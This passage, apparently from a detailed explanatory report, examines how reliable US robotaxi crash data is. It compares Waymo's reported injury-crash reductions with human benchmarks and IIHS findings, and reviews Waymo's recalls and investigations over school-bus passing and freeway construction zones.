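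The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, says the data can't support valid statistical comparisons, partly because it lacks this context. Several organisations asked for changes to the order in 2026, but NHTSA refused to add mileage, arguing that this would change the programme's focus and increase the burden on companies. The agency can still ask for mileage during an investigation.

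Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, so most studies of robotaxi crash rates are about Waymo. Tesla also publishes mileage totals, but it chooses how to report them. For companies that publish no mileage, researchers can compare only the mix of crashes, as Jang did, and cannot tell how often crashes happen.

### Crashes that manufacturers don't hear about

A robotaxi operator monitors its fleet and usually knows about a crash at once. A Level 2 car normally belongs to a private owner, and its manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the car transmits the right data or someone tells it. Even then, the manufacturer may not find out that driver assistance was on. NHTSA points out that a company with good data connections can report more crashes than its rivals simply because it detects more of them.

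Two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise feature show that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash promptly. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car in San Antonio and killed one person. The NTSB found that Ford learned of the crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E hit a stationary car in Philadelphia, and two people died. Ford learned of that crash a month later, when investigators contacted the company.

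Both cars could send data to Ford, but the company had not designed its data programmes to transmit signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. It learned of at least 16 of these crashes from drivers or their representatives. Only two reports listed the car's data as the source, and according to the description in one of those, the driver reported the crash.

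NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data on Level 2 crashes is "likely not comprehensive". It recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash (recommendation H-26-2). Until such a rule exists, a low crash count may mean that a system rarely crashes, that few people use it, or that its manufacturer seldom learns of its crashes.

### Withheld narratives

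Each report includes a narrative, the company's own description of what happened. The company may claim that parts of it are confidential business information, and may do the same for the automation version and whether the car was within its operational design domain. It must mark the words it wants to withhold and justify the request, and the public file then shows a redaction notice in their place. The information stays confidential unless NHTSA's chief counsel rejects the claim.

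A redacted report might show that a car and a cyclist collided at a junction in daylight, but not whether the car failed to detect the cyclist, detected the cyclist and turned anyway, or was stationary when the cyclist ran into it. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests cars, argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA answered that federal law on business secrets binds it, but that it would keep reviewing what it could release.

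NHTSA also removes the exact date and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number to protect privacy. This makes it harder to match a report to police records or a news story.

Even a complete narrative can leave out important facts. Jang used a language model to judge from the narratives alone which crashes people would normally report to the police, then checked the answers against the other fields in the reports. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, at least 20 had narratives that omitted the deployment. A researcher who reads only the narratives would underestimate how serious some crashes were.

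### Reports are not crashes

One crash can produce several rows in NHTSA's files. A company may file a report and later an updated version, and under the older rules a second company often had to report the same crash. Cruise and General Motors reported many of the same crashes, as did Waymo and Transdev. The 2025 amendment generally requires only one of the companies involved to report, unless another has materially different information.

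NHTSA gives each report an identifier and a version number, and tries to link reports of the same crash with a "Same Incident ID". Jang used these to reduce the automated-driving files step by step:

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All filings, 2021 to August 2026 | 3,773 |
| Latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Automation confirmed as engaged | 3,253 |
| Parking lots removed | 3,031 |
| Reports of the same incident merged | 2,668 |

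Counting every row would overstate the number of separate incidents on public roads by 41%. IIHS had to remove hundreds of redundant records for its own study.

Other fields need care because companies fill them in differently. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered "Remote". Jang found that selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 returned 456 crashes, of which 455 were Waymo's. Including remote operators raised the total to 576. A researcher who selected only "None" could conclude that Cruise had no driverless crashes.

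Tow-aways are also a poor measure of severity. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed. An operator may tow a robotaxi because it can no longer drive itself, even when a human could still drive it.

### California's reports

California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes since 2014, seven years before the federal order. The state's rule covers any amount of property damage, according to IIHS, so a scratch too minor for NHTSA's files can still appear in California's. Companies send the reports to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing and operating the cars. In a study cited by Jang, Favarò and colleagues found that most of the crashes reported from 2014 to 2017 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle struck the self-driving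 car, usually at or near zero speed.

The California Public Utilities Commission separately licenses companies to carry passengers and collects data on their trips. This data helps show how much each service is growing, but it covers only California.

The DMV has also long collected "disengagement" reports from companies that test with a driver. A disengagement occurs when the system fails or the test driver takes over for safety. News articles have often ranked companies by miles per disengagement, but this is a poor measure of safety for several reasons:

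- **Judgement.** A cautious test driver takes over early and often. A company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make testing more dangerous.
- **Roads.** One takeover every 1,000 miles in central San Francisco may reflect better driving than one every 20,000 miles on quiet suburban streets.
- **Consequences.** The count gives the same weight to a takeover that prevented a collision and one that made no difference.
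- **Coverage.** A robotaxi without a test driver has nobody to take over, so the measure does not cover the driverless service that passengers use.

Since July 2026, California law has also allowed police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices could record some mistakes that do not end in a crash, although how many are issued will depend on where police are watching.

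### Human crashes and human miles

Researchers judge a robotaxi's crash rate by comparing it with that of human drivers, whose crashes they usually count from police records. Drivers generally have to report a crash if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, though the amount varies by state. Many don't report, sometimes to avoid higher insurance premiums. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported.

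Waymo uses an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so 100 injury crashes in police records represent about 147 actual ones (100/0.68). Without this correction, human drivers would appear safer than they are. For crashes that damage only property, Waymo's safety page cites two estimates of the unreported share from the same NHTSA study, 60% and 69.7%. With the first, 100 recorded crashes represent 250 actual ones, and with the second, 330, so comparisons of minor crashes depend heavily on which estimate is used.

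A national estimate may also be wrong for a particular city. Waymo does not correct the human figures for crashes with airbag deployment, because no estimate exists, and it does not correct those for serious injuries either. If police records omit some of those human crashes, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

The $1,000 threshold does not make human and robotaxi crash data equivalent. IIHS points out that a light impact can break an expensive sensor, so the same bump may cause more than $1,000 in damage to a robotaxi but not to an ordinary car. Robotaxi operators also have stronger reasons than human drivers do to report every qualifying crash.

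States also have to estimate how far people drive, largely from traffic counts, because nobody records every trip. If the estimate is 10% too high, the human crash rate comes out about 9% too low, which makes robotaxis look worse by comparison. Researchers also have to compare similar roads and vehicles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers covers passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

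### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Even with perfect records, a comparison can go wrong if the two sides use different units. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have driven 200 miles, so

crash rate = 1 crash / 200 miles

crashed-vehicle rate = 2 vehicles / 200 miles = 1 per 100 miles

Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. If one of the cars is a robotaxi, its operator reports one crash in the 100 miles that the robotaxi drove, which is a crashed-vehicle rate. Comparing that with a human rate of one crash per 200 miles would make the robotaxi look twice as bad, even though both cars drove the same distance and were in the same crash.

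The error is smaller if some crashes involve only one vehicle. If 30% of human crashes involve one vehicle and 70% involve two, the average is 1.7 vehicles per crash, so mixing the units inflates the robotaxi's relative rate by 70% instead of 100%.

Counting crashes instead of the vehicles involved can reverse a conclusion. If human drivers have four two-car crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has six crashes with human-driven cars over the same distance, the robotaxis' rate looks 50% worse. But the four human crashes involve eight vehicles, so the robotaxis are involved in 25% fewer crashes per mile than human-driven cars.

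Waymo avoids this error by using crashed-vehicle rates for its human benchmarks. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police data would not include the car as a crashed vehicle.

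## How often do Waymo's robotaxis crash compared with human drivers?

Waymo reports that its robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. The figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the vehicle, through June 2026. IIHS applied its own method to an earlier and much shorter record and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

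### The figures through June 2026

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmark, which is Waymo's estimate of the rate for people driving in the same places, is 3.77. Multiplying each rate by the distance gives the number of crashes:

Waymo: 0.67 × 271.3 ≈ 182

Human drivers: 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023

The difference is 841 crashes, or 82%. The count includes injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo, no matter who was at fault.

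The result for serious injuries is based on far fewer crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes, a 94.8% reduction, which works out to 3 crashes against an expected 58. The city figures imply that two of the three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix. With six crashes instead of three, the reduction would be 90%. The count could still rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm serious injuries and lists a case as "unknown" until it gets the report.

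| | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phoenix** | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| **San Francisco** | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| **Los Angeles** | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| **Austin** | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| **Atlanta** | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| **All five** | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

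Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers, so it has a large influence on the total. In the other four cities together, the reduction is 73%, which is still large. The overall reduction of 82% therefore depends considerably on the accuracy of San Francisco's benchmark.

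The gain also varies by type of crash. The table gives the main types of injury crash.

| | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicles meeting at an intersection** | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| **Front of one vehicle into the rear of another** | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| **Pedestrian** | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| **Single vehicle** | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| **Vehicles side by side** | 68 | 12 | −82% |
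| **Cyclist** | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| **Motorcycle** | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Intersections account for almost half of the 841 fewer crashes. Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement in the table and make up nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have. This is probably because a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Airbag data fits this explanation. An airbag went off in at least one vehicle in about 80 of Waymo's crashes, again 82% fewer than the expected 437. But the Waymo's own airbags went off in only about 13 of those crashes. Frontal airbags fire mainly when the front of a car hits something, so in most of these crashes the other vehicle probably took the harder frontal impact.

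### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas.

Suppose human drivers in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 75% of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is

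0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.0

A fleet with one crash per million miles would then crash 80% less often than human drivers, compared with 64% less often if the city average were used. Waymo introduced this adjustment in October 2024. It is reasonable in principle, but it needs estimates of human mileage for small areas, which are probably less reliable than those for a whole county.

The benchmark also includes the 32% correction for injury crashes missing from police records. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

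The estimated number of crashes avoided is sensitive to the correction for unreported crashes. In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. Waymo cautiously assumed at least one injured person per crash, but 841 is still an estimate, not a minimum. Without the correction, it would be about 514.

Waymo gives 95% confidence intervals to show how much chance could have affected its results, treating crashes as rare, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution. For 182 crashes, the interval is about 157 to 210, which means a reduction of 79% to 85%. For the three serious crashes, it is 0.6 to 8.8, which means a reduction of 85% to 99%. These intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark. If the share of crashes that go unreported in San Francisco differs from the national estimate, data from more miles will not correct the error.

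### Freeways and deaths

Waymo now offers some freeway rides, but it compares crash rates only for surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles. Its results therefore don't show how safe the cars are at freeway speeds.

Freeway miles could also distort the surface-street result. Waymo does not say in its summary whether the 271.3 million miles include any, and the published difference of 841 crashes is based on the full total. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile, so including them would make Waymo look safer. The effect is probably small. Even if a tenth of the miles were on freeways and no injury crashes happened there, the reduction on surface streets would still be 80%.

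Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. If human drivers on comparable streets were involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would be expected to have 2.7 over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet with the same rate would have about a 7% chance of having none over that distance, so even a record of no fatal crashes would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A fleet would need to drive more than two billion miles to have a good chance of detecting a rate half that of human drivers.

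The "serious injury or worse" category includes fatal crashes, so at most three of the confirmed crashes in that category were fatal. The large reduction in the category makes a lower death rate likely but does not prove it, because the crashes that kill people may differ from those that injure them.

Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software would prevent many of the fatal mistakes people make. However, simulating human crashes cannot reveal the kinds of crashes that only an automated car would cause.

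### Earlier crash and insurance studies

Waymo's researchers published the method before applying it to the current mileage. Kusano and colleagues (2024) compared 7.1 million rider-only miles with human driving. According to Jang's summary, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% lower, but its rate of all police-reported crashes was only 55% lower. In 2025 the researchers extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into 11 types, and published the results in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The largest reduction was at intersections, as in the newer data.

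Peer reviewers can check whether a method is sound and the conclusions follow, but they don't normally collect the data again. Each mileage total, from 7.1 million to 271.3 million, also includes the earlier miles, so the agreement among the results is not independent confirmation.

Insurance liability claims are a rough indicator of fault, because each one means that somebody has asked the vehicle's operator or its insurer to pay. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims involving human drivers. According to Waymo (2024), the human data included more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

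Waymo had only nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims in the comparison, as Jang (2026) notes in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25. With only two injury claims, chance alone could put the reduction in injury claims anywhere between about 71% and 99%. An earlier study by the same group covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims.

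Insurance claims can capture crashes that police records miss, since a driver who never calls the police may still file a claim. But claims are also imperfect, because people sometimes file them long after a crash and insurers sometimes pay to avoid a dispute. Since the two sources have different weaknesses, agreement between them is better evidence than either alone.

### The IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, produced the most useful outside check. The three IIHS researchers took the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed under the Standing General Order from 2021 to 2024, and reduced them as follows:

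1. They removed duplicates, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or no real crash took place. About a quarter of the reported crashes dropped out, leaving 736.
2. They read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. An airbag deployment counted as reportable. A crash after which someone complained of pain but left the scene did not.
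3. This left 159 crashes, or 22%, of which 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies.
4. They calculated crash rates for Waymo alone, because they had no mileage for the others. Of its 89 crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles.

Waymo's robotaxis had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years. At the human rate, they would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance. The reduction is roughly 59% to 75% after allowing for chance in Waymo's crash count. IIHS also reports 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes.

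The results by city differ from Waymo's, most of all in San Francisco and Austin:

| | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Phoenix** | −76% | −71% |
| **San Francisco** | −35% | −90% |
| **Los Angeles** | −71% | −65% |
| **Austin** | +4% | −84% |
| **All cities studied** | −68% | −82% |
| **All cities, injury crashes only** | −81% | −82% |

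Most of the gap between 68% and 82% arises because the IIHS total includes crashes that only damaged property, whereas Waymo's headline figure covers injuries. When IIHS counted only injury crashes, the gap almost disappeared.

The IIHS comparison probably also understates Waymo's advantage for minor crashes. The researchers counted every Waymo crash that a person would normally report, but only those human crashes that people did report. If half of comparable human crashes went unreported, people would have had about 400 crashes instead of 200, and Waymo's reduction would be 84%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers had already excluded the kinds of crash that people seldom report.

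The San Francisco result is harder to explain. Waymo (2025) said in its release notes that police data in California systematically misses crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. But IIHS found a 71% reduction in Los Angeles, which is also in California. The rest of the difference may come from the local adjustment, which raises the benchmark if Waymo drives mainly in the most dangerous parts of a city, or from the earlier period. The published results do not separate these causes. Waymo's advantage in minor crashes in San Francisco is therefore much less certain than the 90% figure for injuries might suggest.

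Austin's figure means little because Waymo only began limited operation there in 2024. If human drivers would have had five crashes over the same distance, one more or one fewer Waymo crash would change the result by 20 percentage points.

The result for front-to-rear crashes was weak because Waymo's cars are still exposed to other drivers' mistakes. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

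Researchers had to read the descriptions by hand, which will become impractical as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said the driverless cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present data system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### What kinds of crash do driverless cars have?

Jang compared the mix of crash types, rather than crash rates, between 828 automated-driving crashes from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of police-recorded crashes involving human drivers. Jang used a language model to sort the automated-driving crashes into the national sample's crash types.

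Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes under every definition Jang tried. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. Waymo's own data also shows some of its largest gains over human drivers at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

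The second finding is more secure. The model identified the type of crash correctly only 74% of the time, but it tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle, so correcting its errors would strengthen the result. Jang could not measure how often the model mislabelled turns across another vehicle's path. The federal data fields allow only a rough check, which does not confirm the difference under some assumptions.

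For rear-end crashes, Jang divided the number of times the automated car struck another vehicle by the number of times another vehicle struck it. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because each ordinary rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. For driverless cars it was 0.121 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), which means they were hit from behind about eight times for every time they rear-ended another vehicle.

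A low ratio could mean that the cars rarely hit anyone or that they often brake so abruptly that others hit them. In the IIHS data, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they hit human drivers, which is evidence against Waymo provoking many rear-end crashes. Some abrupt braking may still cause crashes that a smoother driver would avoid. The IIHS figures also give a ratio of 0.09/0.60, or 0.15, close to Jang's.

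Jang identified three features of the federal data that can distort such comparisons:

- **Towing.** If any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, including the towing of lightly damaged robotaxis, reversing crashes appear to be 10.3 times as common a share for driverless cars as for human drivers, and sideswipes 2.2 times. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained, and the figure for sideswipes fell to 0.34.
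- **Empty vehicles.** About 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Such a car has no passenger to injure, which makes its crashes look milder.
- **Coding of driverless operation.** Cruise coded its driverless crashes differently from Waymo, so a narrow search misses them. Jang's main findings hold with or without them.

Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human-driven cars. When Jang looked only at occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of this gap, although trips with passengers may also differ in route and time of day.

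Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall to 72% if all its cars had been occupied and injury crashes had risen in the same proportion as in Jang's data, to about 284 instead of 182. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The second point is stronger because the reduction in crashes that set off airbags is similar and doesn't depend on passengers.

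### Objections to the comparison

Critics can fairly point out that Waymo chose the method, supplied the mileage and wrote the descriptions of its crashes. The wording of such descriptions can affect how crashes are classified. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but Jang, using a language model to read the companies' descriptions, identified only 7 of them. Human readers might be misled too, which is a reason for caution about the crash types in the IIHS study. Jang's ratio of 0.121 avoids this problem because it is based on the recorded points of contact.

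Waymo has also stopped featuring the comparisons that are harder to interpret and less favourable to it. In June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from its main page, citing gaps in California's records, but kept them in its downloadable files. In September 2025 it announced it would stop comparing crashes with any property damage, because new federal reporting rules had made them impossible to match with human data. Both reasons are sound, but the changes leave outsiders with less evidence about minor crashes.

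However, federal law requires Waymo to report every known injury crash. Waymo publishes the report numbers and the files behind its results, so others can repeat the analysis. IIHS made its own choices about method and reached nearly the same result for injuries, although it too relied on Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's cars actually crashed as often as human drivers, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan said in a comment published by Waymo (2026) that the consistency of the results across locations supported the conclusions.

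Another objection is that the human average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo answers that the average is the right benchmark for measuring how its service changes road safety today. For its own safety tests, it also uses a stricter model, a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the danger. It cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how far people drive in that state. If impairment and distraction caused 40% of human injury crashes but accounted for a negligible share of the miles, the benchmark would fall to 2.26, and Waymo's rate would still be 70% lower. The true share of crashes is uncertain, but it would have to be above 80% to remove Waymo's advantage.

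Time of day could bias the result. Crash rates are higher late at night, but public mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the hours when its cars drive. The comparison understates the robotaxis' advantage if they do more of their driving at night than other cars, and overstates it if they do less. The five areas also have little snow, so the results cannot be used to predict performance in northern winters.

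Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, and newer cars have better safety equipment. The Swiss Re study accounted for this by also comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Against these cars, Waymo's reduction in property-damage claims was 86% instead of 88%, and its reduction in injury claims was 90% instead of 92%. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference in claims, though the injury result is uncertain because there were few injury claims.

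A company fleet also gets professional upkeep, while some private drivers put off replacing worn tyres or brakes. Upkeep could explain some of Waymo's lower crash rate, but it is unlikely to account for 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Taxis and human ride-hailing cars would be a better comparison, but Waymo says no public data covers both their crashes and their mileage well enough. The existing comparison measures Waymo's whole service, including its maintenance, maps, cautious driving and choice of roads as well as its sensors.

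Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concerns that the data comes from mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare. A low crash rate in Phoenix does not show that the rate would be as low on rural roads, and three serious crashes are too few to reveal a danger that arises once in a billion miles.

The record also combines many versions of the software. In the study of insurance pricing, Jang argues that each release changes the risk, so the mid-2023 system differs from the mid-2024 one. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable result. Comparing Waymo's successive reports still gives a rough check. Through March 2026 it reported 707 fewer injury crashes, also a reduction of 82%. Subtracting the totals through March from the latest ones leaves about 27 injury crashes between April and June, against 161 expected, or 83%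 fewer. There is no sign that safety has recently declined, but a brief problem could be hard to detect. At four million miles a week, a faulty release that doubled the injury crash rate for two weeks would add only about five crashes and lower the cumulative reduction by half a percentage point.

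## What do Waymo's recalls and investigations show that crash rates do not?

Waymo's robotaxis have passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes many times, with no reported collisions. Crash rates leave out such mistakes, so the best public evidence about them comes from Waymo's recall reports and from government investigations.

A recall is a manufacturer's formal report to NHTSA about a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns its cars and usually fixes them with a software update, often before it files the report.

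A car can make the same mistake, such as driving past a stopped school bus, for different reasons. It may fail to detect the bus or its flashing lights. It may detect them but misinterpret the scene, for example by predicting that the bus is about to leave. Or it may interpret the scene correctly and still plan to drive on. Better sensors would mainly help with detection failures.

### School buses

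State laws require drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week and concludes that similar incidents had probably happened before.

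The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then continued while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo in a letter whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

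Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December because a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes drive on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release of August 20. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus, so the car moved to make room.

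These cars had slowed or stopped for the bus, so they had detected it. Their software misinterpreted what the situation required and also made the wrong decision, because it prioritized getting out of the way over staying still for the flashing lights. Waymo's update reversed that priority and reached every affected car by November 17. At the time of the recall, Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

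The violations continued. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus in clear daylight. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the car drove on.

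This violation had a different cause from the one in the recall. The car's software could not determine what it had detected and requested help from a human agent, who gave the wrong answer. The software accepted that answer, although Waymo has said it can reject an agent's advice. The NTSB has not yet explained why the car could not recognise the signals itself or why the agent missed them. Two days later, another Waymo passed an Austin bus on a route for students with special needs.

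On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to determine whether the December remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 cars, about three-quarters of Waymo's fleet. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is confidential. A query can lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

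The update may have made incidents less frequent, even though most of them happened after it. Waymo drove roughly 18 million miles in the about nine weeks when the faulty release was in wide use, and at least 38 million in the 19 weeks from the update to the end of March. Most incidents could therefore fall after the update even if the number per mile had halved. But the update clearly did not stop the behaviour, and a halved rate would be a poor result for a defect that endangers children.

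Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, which St-Pierre (2026) also reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging because the period includes the first months of the new school year. However, schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires a camera or a witness and someone who decides to issue it. Data on how often Waymo's cars encountered a stopped bus and how often they waited correctly would be better evidence.

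### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area incidents to the cars giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a bad decision, such as avoiding a merging truck by entering a lane the car had identified as closed. The second could be a failure of detection or interpretation. The cars probably detected the cones, since they drove between them, but may not have recognized that the row of cones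 meant the lane was closed. Waymo does not say which explanation applies to which car.

Saying that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the ramp signs is just as ambiguous. The cameras may have failed to pick out the signs, or the software may have read them without connecting them to the ramp.

Waymo's update covered both possibilities. It made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave the zones higher priority than other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote agents to help a car that had entered a zone. The company began to resume freeway driving on June 25.

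In November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break on Highway 280, in which officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on November 11 by barring Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways. A spokesman told KQED that the repeated incursions posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The restriction applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for public service and for testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

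Waymo said nobody was hurt at the Highway 101 site and its cars hit nothing there. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets to evaluate its performance, but planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The pause affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

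On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Machine Record, an online register of such cases. One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The other covers intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. One press report said Waymo had already installed an update for the second problem but was still developing a remedy for the closed lanes. California will lift its restriction only when Waymo demonstrates it has corrected the problem, and there was no sign of that by late November.

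The cause of the Highway 101 incidents is not public, but knowing the cars' speed would help identify it. Waymo's June update should have made them slow down as soon as they detected a possible construction zone. If they drove through at normal speed, they probably never recognised the zone, but if they slowed and continued, the decision to keep going was at fault.

The car at the traffic break probably detected the patrol vehicles, since it tried to pass them, but did not recognize that the officers were holding traffic back. The second November recall concerns intersections, so it may not cover this mistake.

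### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was empty. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The front right of the Waymo struck her and she fell. She then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

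The Waymo had been travelling at 17 mph where the speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, braked hard, and was moving at under 6 mph when it hit her. Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

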